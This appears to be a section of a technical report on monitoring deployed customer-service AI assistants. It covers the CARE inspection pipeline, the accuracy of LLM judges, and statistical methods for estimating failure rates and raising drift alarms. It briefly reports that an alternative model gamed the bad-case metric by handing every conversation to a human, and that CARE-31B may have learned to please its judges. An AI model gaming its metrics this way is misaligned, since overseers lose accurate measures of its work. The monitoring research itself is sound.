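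A user's next message is a weak guide to whether the last reply satisfied them. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, studied 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations whose users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such a reply, so flagging messages at random would be right about that often. The best of twelve methods was right about 33% of the time, averaged across all possible cut-offs. Some messages made sense only when read with the previous one. For example, a dissatisfied user who had asked for a shop's Instagram biography typed "SHORTER", which hardly shows dissatisfaction on its own. The data set is small and covers general ChatGPT use, not customer service.

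### From frozen conversation to verdict

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection process that uses these signals only as hints. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, built CARE for the assistant that handles complaints about food orders in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four Gulf states. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with CARE-31B, a smaller model it had trained from an open one. While both models served customers, CARE inspected CARE-31B's conversations around the clock. A third model, from an outside developer, judged the conversations so that CARE-31B never graded itself.

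Each inspection starts by saving a fixed set of conversations, together with the tool results, the order's status and the policy that applied. This prevents anyone from dropping awkward conversations from the total, and it means every judge sees the same evidence even if the order has since arrived.

The judges can't see which model version produced a conversation, which experiment it belonged to, or how an earlier system scored it. Given the same evidence, their verdict must be the same whatever this background information is. If a judge had access to an earlier failing verdict, it could repeat that verdict without examining what the assistant did.

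A screening model then gives every conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It also reports whether the defect is visible, how many places in the record support it, and how far the verdict would depend on missing data. Low ratings, long chats and repeated requests for a human can raise the score, but a conversation needs stronger evidence to enter the high-confidence group.

CARE can fully review only a limited number of conversations, so it selects them from three groups. The highest-scoring conversations yield the most failures immediately. Those close to the screener's threshold show where its judgment is uncertain. CARE also samples low-scoring conversations and rare types, because reviewers would otherwise never see new kinds of failure that the screener doesn't recognise, and its blind spots would persist. Purely random selection would use most of the review capacity on ordinary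 conversations.

For each selected conversation, an analyst model writes a structured record of what the customer wanted, which procedure the assistant chose, what the assistant did or promised, and whether that broke a rule. The analyst model must also assess whether the evidence is sufficient and, if there is a defect, suggest a cause and a fix. It must cite the specific evidence for every conclusion. A separate reviewer model then challenges the record and can send it back for correction.

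| Outcome | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | The reviewer confirms a failure, and the record identifies one faulty turn with complete evidence | CARE looks for the cause |
| Expected | The assistant followed the policy, even if the conversation looked suspicious | The screener gets an example of harmless behaviour |
| Inconclusive | The evidence can't settle the question | The case stays unresolved or goes to a person |
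| Fail | The review itself broke down | Nobody treats the case as evidence about the assistant |

### Why the confirmed rate is too low

The confirmed-bad rate is the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of all frozen conversations, including those that no reviewer examined. Suppose a day has 10,000 conversations and 300 of them contain a failure. Reviewers examine 400 conversations, 180 of which contain a failure. They confirm 150 of those failures and leave 30 inconclusive. The confirmed-bad rate is 150/10,000, or 1.5%, but the true rate is 3%, because it also counts the 30 inconclusive failures and the 120 in conversations that nobody reviewed.

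Jiang and colleagues therefore call the rate a conservative lower bound if every confirmed failure is real. It is still a lower bound if some confirmations are false, as long as they don't outnumber the missed failures. In the example, 20 of the 150 confirmations could be wrong and 1.5% would still be well below the true rate. But a judge that flagged hundreds of harmless conversations could push the measured rate above the true one.

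The rate also depends on how many conversations the company reviews. If it halved its review capacity and confirmed only 90 failures, the rate would fall to 0.9% even though customers would be no better off. A manager who sees the rate fall should first ask how many conversations CARE reviewed.

### The customer who wanted dessert

On 1 August 2026 a customer in Saudi Arabia wrote that a payment had gone through but the order had never been confirmed. The assistant asked which order the customer meant and showed a card suggesting one from a restaurant that Jiang and colleagues call Merchant B. The customer replied that the order was from Merchant A. The assistant looked up Merchant B's order anyway and reported that it had been delivered and had no refund request.

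The customer corrected the assistant, saying the new order was for desserts from Merchant A. The assistant's next message acknowledged this, but the card below it still showed Merchant B. The customer pressed "confirm". The assistant then said the customer had confirmed a completed order, so a specialist should look into the other one. The conversation went to a human without the assistant ever having looked up the dessert order.

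The reviewer confirmed a failure with high confidence and placed the first error at the lookup of Merchant B's order. The inspection took 18.5 minutes, more than three times as long as the conversation. A reviewer who saw only the text could easily have misjudged this case, because the message after the correction was right, the mistake was in the card, and the customer's click would have looked like agreement.

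The tool that identifies the customer's order had returned Merchant B's number three times, twice after the correction. The verdict didn't establish whether the fault lay with the tool or with the model for ignoring a customer who was contradicting the tool.

### Attribution and controlled replay

CARE sorts confirmed failures by cause before anyone changes the model. The middle column below gives possible explanations for the dessert case, not findings.

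| Cause | How it could explain the wrong order | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It used the old order number although the customer had named another restaurant | Train it on a corrected decision |
| Written policy or prompt | The instructions were unclear about when a customer has rejected an order | Rewrite the instructions |
| Tool or surrounding software | The lookup kept returning the old order | Repair the software |
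| Judge | The reviewer misread the procedure | Discard the verdict and recalibrate the judge |
| Infrastructure | A timeout kept the new order out of the system | Restore the service and record no verdict on quality |

The timing of a change is not enough to identify the cause of a failure. If the shop edits its returns page on the day that wrong answers begin, the edit may be the cause, but the provider may also have changed the model that day. Where possible, CARE uses controlled replay, which reruns the case and varies the model, the instructions or the tool separately.

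For the dessert order, engineers could first make the tool return no order number. If the assistant then asked the customer to choose again, the tool's output contributed to the error. They could then restore the old number and try a different model. If that model also asked the customer, a better model would have avoided the error despite the faulty tool. Both results are possible at once, and CARE allows a case to have several causes or an unknown one. As with stored tests, engineers need to run each replay several times.

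If the earliest fault is in a tool, the case goes to software repair even if the model made mistakes later, because those mistakes were based on bad information. Training on such a case could teach the model to treat order numbers as unreliable in general, and that behavior would remain after someone fixed the tool.

When the model is at fault, CARE cuts the conversation at the model's first wrong decision. An outside model (GPT-5.6 Sol) then writes the smallest correction justified by the information available at that point. For example, if a tool had returned only "not picked up" and the assistant claimed that the kitchen was still cooking, the correction can remove the claim but can't add a status that became known later. The correction can be used in training after an independent check. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often CARE attributes failures correctly, so some corrections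 may have trained the model to compensate for mistakes that weren't its own.

### What five updates achieved

Meituan compared the versions on 559 simulated conversations, in which a language model played the customer and software tracked orders and refunds. Meituan then judged the transcripts with the same inspection procedure. The bad-case rates below come from these simulations, while the satisfaction figures come from real customers whom CARE-31B and GPT-5.4 served during the same period.

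| Version of CARE-31B | Bad-case rate | Simulated cases passed | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 6.42% | 93.00% | −4.6 points |
| Update 1 | 4.35% | 93.12% | −8.0 points |
| Update 2 | 4.72% | 94.58% | −4.9 points |
| Update 3 | 4.47% | 95.30% | −3.1 points |
| Update 4 | 4.11% | 95.17% | +0.3 points |
| Update 5 | 1.97% | 94.10% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, for comparison | 4.60% | 96.80% | n/a |

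The final bad-case rate of 1.97% is 11 cases out of 559, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.4. More than half of the improvement since the first update's 4.35% came from the last update, which also passed slightly fewer cases. The 1.7-point lead in satisfaction is not statistically significant (p = 0.47), so the online result is a tie.

An assistant can also have a low bad-case rate because it does very little. In one experiment, a different training method produced a model that handed conversations to a human in the first turn. Its bad-case rate was 1.88%, lower than CARE-31B's, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Meituan therefore averages the two scores when deciding whether a version may advance to an online comparison and human approval.

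The company graded its own system with another developer's model and has not yet reported how the verdicts compare with those of human reviewers in the languages it serves. It also had a reason to want a good result, since replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%. Outside models found the failures, wrote the corrections and judged the outcome, so CARE-31B may partly have learned to give answers that such models rate highly. The satisfaction ratings are a useful check because they come from customers, but they can't confirm that failures fell by two thirds, because customers who believe a wrong answer also give good ratings.

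### A cheaper route through the handoff

Wu and colleagues locate failures more narrowly, in the steps that lead from a question to a help article. In a test with 309 questions, the search included the right article in its 50 results 97% of the time. A ranking program then sorted the results and put the right article first only 56% of the time. The language model read the top 20 and chose correctly in 81% of cases. Replacing that model, Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-4o changed the result by less than one percentage point.

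The log pointed to the ranking program as the source of the wrong answers. A team that saw only the answers might have paid for a larger model instead. After retraining, the ranking program put the right article first in 79.2% of relevant turns in a separate test, up from 69.4%. The share of conversations in which every turn was correct rose from 86.5% to 88.5%, or four more out of 200. Training the language model to choose better between answering and asking for clarification raised that share to 92.5%.

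Support staff provide some of the platform's ground truth as they work. When the assistant hands over a conversation, the employee sees the question, the attempted answer and the candidate articles, and marks the article that would have solved the problem. If that article was among the candidates but ranked low, the case becomes training data for the ranking program. If no article fits, someone may need to write one. Engineers replay past conversations before they release any change.

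This takes much less work than a separate review, because the employee has to understand the customer's problem anyway. But handoffs include only escalated conversations, so they would miss the confident yes about the coat. CARE's sample of conversations that didn't look suspicious could catch it. A small deployer could label every handoff and also read a few random conversations each week.

After launch, reviewers judged 1,508 conversations from each system and found 89.52% of the new system's correct, compared with 79.00% of the old system's. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points, not by random assignment, so part of the gap may be due to the new system getting easier questions.

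### How often model judges agree with people

A percentage of agreement can mislead when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 conversations are bad, a judge that approves all of them agrees with an expert 95% of the time and finds nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. For the judge that approves everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.95, so κ is 0.

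Judges do best when they have something definite to check. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave a judge written subgoals for each task and measured a κ of 0.84 to 0.92 with human raters. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement on legal questions that had official answers. Nearly all the disagreements arose because the judge was too strict, and it passed only about 3% of wrong answers. Strictness is a good kind of error for monitoring because it takes staff time but lets few mistakes through. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) examined 60 replies from an enterprise support system and found 88% agreement with two experts about hallucinations and 84% about whether the reply addressed the problem.

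*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) found much lower agreement between humans and its judge, GPT-5.4, when it tested a policy assistant for students. κ was 0.40 on whether an answer followed from the retrieved passages and only 0.14 on whether it was correct, where the judge was more lenient than the humans. The passages the judge received also can't show whether the search found the right page.

Judges can also raise far too many alarms. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had two people label 208 verdicts on four rules for a simulated flight-booking assistant. The two people agreed almost perfectly, but the judge matched them only 39.6% of the time. All of its reports that the assistant had acted without the customer's confirmation were wrong. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a telecoms company's system for writing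 database queries. Two experts rechecked 234 of the judge's verdicts, mostly ones where it had raised a problem, and found that 148 (63%) were false alarms. That figure reflects what staff face when they work through the flags, not the judge's overall error rate, because the sample concentrated on disputed cases.

Better instructions make judges more accurate. At Nubank, three analysts labelled at most a few hundred conversations for most checks and explained their decisions, and software used the explanations to rewrite the judge's instructions. On four checks, accuracy rose from 58–78% to 73–89%. One of the original judges had been right 69% of the time, less than the 78% it would have scored by always giving the more common verdict. Gupta and colleagues found that versions with fewer judged failures generally had more satisfied customers, so even imperfect judges were useful for comparing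 versions.

Human labels need checking too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that combining several people's labels into one can make a judge look as good as a human when those people disagreed. Its examples are descriptions of computer code, but the same problem arises when moderators disagree about directive language. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of spoken retail and telecoms conversations, a senior annotator settled cases on which three others strongly disagreed. A deployer can also compare the judge with each person separately. A deployer that knows how often its judge errs can correct the estimated failure rate.

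### Errors that several judges share

Adding judges helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. This task resembles checking an answer against a policy. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people.

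If the judges erred independently, fewer than one item should have fooled all nine. In fact, 51 did. When the nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, so unanimous approval still leaves roughly one error in eleven. Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

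Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of model built for such decisions, so different judges can agree and still be wrong. At Nubank, two OpenAI models agreed almost perfectly on one check after the improvements (κ = 0.95), but the judge that Nubank compared with its analysts on that check was right only 82% of the time.

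A judge can also share the assistant's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. If both the assistant and the judge assume that shops usually allow a few days' grace, the judge will approve the promise on day 37. Yellow.ai's daily tests were especially prone to this problem because GPT-4.1 both answered and graded.

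Human experts and model judges make some of the same errors when they read the same incomplete log. If the log contains "refund issued" but not the payment system's later rejection, an expert and a model will both approve the conversation, and their agreement will seem to confirm that it went well. Checks against payment and order records are valuable because they don't depend on anyone's reading of the conversation.

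### What to do once a failure is confirmed

The first step is to stop more people from getting the wrong answer, before anyone knows the cause. The shop can send all questions about late returns to staff and let the assistant handle the rest. An aid organisation can have moderators approve each answer on the affected subject, as Signpost did for all answers in its early pilots.

If the failure began with a new version, the deployer can roll back to the previous one, which Meituan keeps available for this purpose. Nubank limits the damage by first giving a new version to between 1% and 5% of customers. If 100,000 people write each day and a faulty version misinforms one in 50, a 1% release misleads 20 people a day instead of 2,000, but rare failures take longer to appear. Rolling back doesn't help if the fault is in the shop's own documents, and restoring old instructions may bring back an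 old policy. After a silent update, the deployer may have no earlier version to return to.

After a repair, such as deleting last winter's holiday policy, the shop can replay the failed conversation and try other questions about returns to check that nothing else broke. The failed conversation then belongs in the regular tests, along with reworded versions, because a fix that works for "can I still get a refund?" may not work for "is it too late to send this back?"

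Repairing the assistant doesn't help the people it has already misinformed. Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot could protect later customers, but not those who had already bought tickets on the same advice. A good log makes it possible to find the people affected. The shop can search for every conversation in which the assistant received the holiday policy. Suppose there are 400, and in 60 of them the assistant promised a refund that the current policy doesn't allow. The shop can write to those 60 customers and either honour the promise or correct it before they pay to post anything back.

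Aid organisations have a harder task because refugees may have changed phone numbers or may share a phone. A message that mentions an asylum claim could endanger a refugee if a relative reads it, so a neutral request to get in touch is safer. If the organisation cannot reach individuals, it can post the correction on the channel where people found the chatbot and ask local partners to pass it on. People with an appeal deadline within the week should hear first, even if the organisation is still working out what went wrong.

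## Estimating failure rates and setting alarms with few checked examples

Even if a deployer repairs every failure it finds, it needs to estimate the failure rate to know how many it missed and whether its assistant is getting worse. Suppose the online shop's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and misinforms the customer in 1% of them, though the shop doesn't know this figure. At three minutes each, checking all the conversations by hand would take 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 30 full-time employees, and nearly all of that time would go to conversations with nothing wrong. Customers' questions also change, from delivery dates in December to returning presents in January, so one month's estimate may not hold for the next.

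### What a random sample can show

Say the shop checks 300 conversations at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5%, the usual cut-off, when p is about 1%, so the sample is still compatible with 1,000 failures a month.

The rule of three is a shortcut that gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases checked. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, applied it to an automated quality gate for their company's food-ordering assistant. The gate caught none of 23 defects that human reviewers had confirmed in test conversations, so its true catch rate might be as high as 3/23, or 13%.

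Finding a few failures also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 3 of the 300 conversations are bad, the best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. The shop would know only that the assistant misinforms between 340 and 2,900 customers a month.

Random checks are impractical for finding the rarest failures. If the assistant shows a customer a stranger's address once in 10,000 conversations, this happens about ten times in a month of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers would have to check about 30,000 conversations, which would take 1,500 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. An automatic check that compares order requests with accounts can cover all 100,000.

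### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

For failures that need human judgment, the shop can learn more from 300 checks by dividing the conversations into groups, called strata, and sampling each group separately. Suppose 10,000 of the month's conversations concern refunds and 8% of them fail, while only 200 of the other 90,000 fail. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 refund conversations. The shop instead checks 150 from each group and finds 12 failures among the refund conversations and none among the rest.

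Dividing 12 by 300 would give a failure rate of 4%, which is much too high because refunds make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the traffic. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to its share of the traffic:

0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.8%

As before, finding no failures in the sample of other conversations doesn't mean there are none. By the rule of three, up to 2% of these 90,000 conversations could be bad, which would be 1,800 failures a month, more than twice the estimate for refunds. A single failure in that sample would have added 600 to the monthly estimate, compared with 67 for each refund failure.

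Even so, these 300 checks give an estimate as precise, on average, as about 590 random checks would. The advantage depends on choosing the groups well. If refund conversations went wrong no more often than others, the equal split would give a less precise estimate than 300 random checks.

Separate rates also help the shop interpret a change in the overall failure rate. If refund questions grow from 10% to 20% of conversations in January, the overall rate rises from 1% to about 1.8% even though the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before.

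To weight a sample back, the shop must know how likely each conversation was to be selected. Many searches for failures don't record this because they serve another purpose. For example, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a way to focus repeated tests on the prompts most likely to have a failure that one quick check missed. This should find more failures for the same money, but the share of tests that fail would be a poor estimate of the share of customers affected.

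### Most flags can be false

A model judge can grade all 100,000 conversations. Suppose it catches 80% of failures (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of good conversations (its specificity). Because good conversations outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, the judge would wrongly flag about 3,000 good conversations along with the 800 failures it catches.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed conversations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
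| Good conversations | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| All conversations | 3,770 | 96,230 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 3.77% of conversations, almost four times the true failure rate, and only about one flag in five marks a real failure. The flagged rate would also fall only slightly, from 3.77% to 3.39%, if the shop halved its failures to 500 a month.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the shop knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards from the flagged rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity and a its false-positive rate, the share of good conversations it wrongly flags (here 3%). The flagged rate f consists of caught failures and false alarms:

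f = sθ + a(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (f − a) / (s − a)

With the shop's numbers, θ = (0.0377 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.0077/0.77 = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

The result is very sensitive to a. If the shop believes that the judge clears 96% of good conversations instead of 97%, the estimate becomes (0.0377 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or −0.3%. A negative failure rate is obviously wrong, but an error in the other direction is more dangerous because it produces a believable number. If the shop assumes 98%, the estimate is 2.3%, more than double the true rate.

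Few deployers can measure specificity to within one percentage point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Among pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. One more mistake on a dissimilar pair would have lowered its specificity from 96.8% to 95.7%. If the shop had measured its judge on 94 good conversations, the estimated failure rate would have been 0.75% with three mistakes and −0.64% with four.

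Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the judge in the confidence interval. For a failure rate, the variance of their estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − a)²

where n is the number of conversations the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and failed conversations on which people checked the judge. Suppose the shop has 500 good and 50 failed ones. The middle term, which comes from the false-positive rate, then accounts for about 99% of the variance, and the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points either way. More machine verdicts would hardly reduce it.

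If people checked 500 random conversations and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 0.9 points. For a rare failure, using a mediocre judge can therefore give a worse estimate than using no judge.

The correction becomes more attractive if the shop can reuse the human labels. With 10,000 labelled good conversations, the margin falls to about 0.5 points. Matching that without the judge would require people to check about 1,660 new conversations every month, so reusing the labels would save work after six months. This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that is good at spotting wrong refund promises may miss most errors about customs charges, so its sensitivity could fall if the shop starts selling abroad, even if nobody changes the judge.

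Other conditions can rule out the correction altogether. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell good conversations from bad, because s − a is then close to zero. The food-ordering gate is an extreme case. It reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and it flagged nothing in 100 test conversations. Its measured sensitivity was also zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and cannot estimate the failure rate. A model judge recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 later conversations, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate.

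The same caution applies to small differences between two versions of an assistant. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports one comparison in which two groups of 300 labels differed by 2.3 percentage points. Changing seven labels would have erased the difference.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People check a random sample of this month's conversations, the judge grades both that sample and all the rest, and the estimate is

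θ = H + η(J − J′)

Here H is the failure rate that people found in the sample, J′ is the rate at which the judge flagged the same sample, J is the rate at which it flagged the other conversations, and η is the weight given to the judge.

Suppose people check 1,000 conversations and find 12 failures, or 1.2%. The judge flags 4.5% of this sample but only 3.77% of the rest. The sample seems to have included slightly too many suspicious conversations by chance, so it probably also included slightly too many failures. Weighting the difference between the judge's two rates by 0.2 lowers the estimate to 1.2% + 0.2 × (3.77% − 4.5%), or about 1.05%.

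A weight of 1 would lower the estimate to 0.47%, which overcorrects because four out of five flags are false. The method is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance, so its errors average out over many samples, but a bad weight makes individual estimates erratic. The best weight for this judge is about 0.2.

Even with the best weight, the 1,000 human checks become worth only about 1,200. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.3% of good conversations instead of 3%, they would be worth more than 2,300. Improving the judge can therefore save more human work than running it on more conversations.

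Prediction-powered inference needs fresh human labels from the traffic being measured. Lee and colleagues show that it can become biased if the labelled conversations differ from the rest, whereas the older correction remains unbiased as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A shop may therefore prefer the older correction if its mix of questions changes but its judge is stable. If it can check a few hundred randomly chosen conversations every month, it should usually prefer prediction-powered inference, since those checks will also reflect new kinds of failure.

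### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A monthly estimate can come too late, so the shop may want an alarm that goes off as soon as the failure rate rises. But repeating an ordinary significance test every day raises the risk of a false alarm. With a 5% threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm even if nothing has changed. Over 30 days with separate samples, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the shop adds each day's results to the earlier ones, the tests overlap, but the risk still grows with every test because one alarming result is enough to set off the alarm, however many reassuring ones came before it.

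Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on streams of scores in which nothing changed. An ordinary rolling-window test, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams. In another set of 60 runs that did contain a change, 16 of the alarms came before the change.

Statisticians call a method anytime-valid if its false-alarm guarantee holds however often someone looks at the results. One such method works like a bet. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and checks conversations at random. Each failure doubles the stake, and each good conversation multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the failure rate is still 1%, the game is fair, because on average the stake is multiplied by

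0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

In a fair game, a balance that starts at 1 and never drops below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The shop can therefore check the balance after every conversation and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, and its risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

If the failure rate has risen, the stake tends to grow. The alarm takes roughly 130 checks on average to go off after a rise to 5%, and roughly 800 after a rise to 2%. For a shop that checks 300 conversations a month, 800 checks is more than two months' work. The shop could detect a problem sooner by setting the alarm at 10 instead of 20, but its risk of a false alarm would double. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as this trade-off between false alarms and delay.

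### Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring

In February 2026, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined an anytime-valid alarm with prediction-powered inference. Their method, PPRM, tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate since monitoring began. At each step it receives a few cases with human labels and a larger number with machine labels, and makes an estimate:

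risk at step t = average human-labelled error + η × (average machine-labelled error in the unlabelled cases − average machine-labelled error in the labelled cases)

The running risk is the average of these estimates over all steps so far. PPRM calculates a lower confidence bound on the running risk that holds at all steps simultaneously, and an upper bound on the pre-launch error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance the deployer chooses, such as half a percentage point.

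The method sets the weight η at each step using only earlier data. If it also used the current data, it could choose the weight that makes the current error look largest, and the guarantee against false alarms would fail. The guarantee holds regardless of how accurate the machine labels are. Bad labels delay the alarm but don't raise the chance of a false alarm above the level the deployer accepted.

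In the main language test, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from five public collections. Each step included one human-labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions that another model had got wrong. The true running risk passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels.

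The machine labels therefore saved about 30 human labels out of 530, and the alarm still came some 220 steps late. The alarm came earlier with a better labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with the weakest model tested. In a further test with inaccurate labels, PPRM did about as well as the monitor that used human labels alone when it could adjust the weight η, but could do worse when η was fixed.

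False alarms stayed below the chosen limit throughout a separate question-answering test. But the main experiments allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25%, which is more than many deployers would accept. A stricter limit would have delayed the alarms further. It is also harder for a shop to notice its failure rate rising from 1% to 2% than to detect a sudden run of questions that the model can't answer.

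The running average causes another delay. Suppose the assistant has failed in 1% of conversations for a year and then starts to fail in 3%. The average since launch takes four more months to reach 1.5%, so with a tolerance of half a percentage point, even a perfect monitor would not raise an alarm until then. The shop could restart the average every month, but each restart adds another risk of a false alarm. With a 5% risk each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46%.

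### Telling a changed judge from a changed assistant

An alarm based on a model judge can also go off because the judge has changed. Li therefore has the judge regrade a fixed set of human-graded examples, called anchors, at regular intervals, not only after known updates. The anchors' answers never change, so if the judge's grades drift from the human grades, the judge must have changed.

Li tested this on two public collections of model outputs. When the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt made the judge give lower grades, which also set off the main alarm, the method correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The judge has to grade anchors often enough to reveal a change before the team acts on the main alarm.

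The same study supports keeping separate results for each topic. When quality fell slightly on only one topic, a monitor with a separate count for each topic detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when a strong judge graded 30% of the items.

Machine grading is cheap compared with human checking. At the prices and text lengths Li assumed, grading 100,000 items would cost $156 with the strong judge and about $20 with the weaker one. Customer service conversations are often longer than that, but even at ten times the price, grading 100,000 of them with the strong judge would probably cost less than paying a person for the 50 hours it takes to check 1,000.

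### Proxies, and answers that become wrong

Many monitoring systems avoid the cost of human verdicts by tracking a proxy, an easy measurement that operators hope will change when quality does. Examples are the length of conversations, the share that end in a handoff, the mix of questions and the average score from a model judge. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources in November 2026 and found that monitoring relies heavily on such measures. Changes in inputs and outputs were among the most commonly monitored, but only two sources included monitoring for concept drift, in which the correct answers change.

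Concept drift can raise the failure rate while leaving every proxy unchanged. If the shop cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14 but the assistant keeps using the old returns page, customers still ask the same questions and give the same ratings, and a judge that was given the old policy still gives the same scores. If 2,000 customers a month ask about purchases between 15 and 30 days old, the failure rate rises by two percentage points.

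After the policy change, some of the anchors' human verdicts are no longer correct, so a judge that correctly applies the new rule will seem to have drifted. The shop has to relabel the affected anchors whenever it changes the policy.

The count of two sources probably understates how many monitoring systems could catch such a change. Naveed and colleagues put measuring accuracy against real outcomes in a separate category, which was much more common. A team that checks fresh answers against the current policy will notice concept drift even if it doesn't use that term.

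There is also little evidence that monitoring tools work in practice. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and 9 reported an evaluation in live use. Evidence is scarcest for generative AI, where two thirds of the sources were tool websites. The review covers only what sources describe, so companies' unpublished practice may be better.

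Naveed and colleagues recommend testing a proxy by checking some flagged and some unflagged cases against later outcomes or expert verdicts. For instance, the shop could take 100 conversations with low ratings and 100 without, then check three weeks later whether each promised refund arrived. If failures are equally common in both groups, ratings don't help find this kind of failure.

A shop can often predict concept drift because it writes its own policies, so it can schedule extra checks for the day a new policy takes effect. An aid organisation often can't, because a government may close a registration office without telling the organisation. Its staff may do better to phone the offices the chatbot names most often than to study the chatbot's scores.

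### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Sampling can't measure how often a failure occurs if none of the checked conversations contains it. OpenAI simulates real use before release to estimate how common various behaviours will be, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such simulations are less precise for rarer behaviours.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test question by measuring its probability of producing a bad answer, which can be above zero even when a single attempt goes well. A tester can ask the same question hundreds of times and count the failures, or in some cases calculate the probability directly from the model. The highest probabilities tend to follow a regular pattern, so testers can use them to predict the highest probability in a much larger set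 of questions.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 typical questions. The riskiest one in 100 fails at least 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest one in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. The method takes the negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, −ln p, which gives 6.9 and 4.6, a drop of one third. If −ln p keeps shrinking by a third whenever the number of questions grows tenfold, it will be about 3.1 for 10,000 questions and 2.0 for 100,000. These values correspond to failure probabilities of about 5% and 13%. The shop should therefore expect its 100,000 monthly conversations to include at least one question that the assistant gets wrong about 13% of the time, compared with 1% for the riskiest question in the test.

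The actual method fits a line through the ten highest values instead of two. In tests of whether models would reveal dangerous information, it used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to set a budget for refunds. The forecasts also depend heavily on which questions are in the small test, and they assume that later questions come from the same mix.

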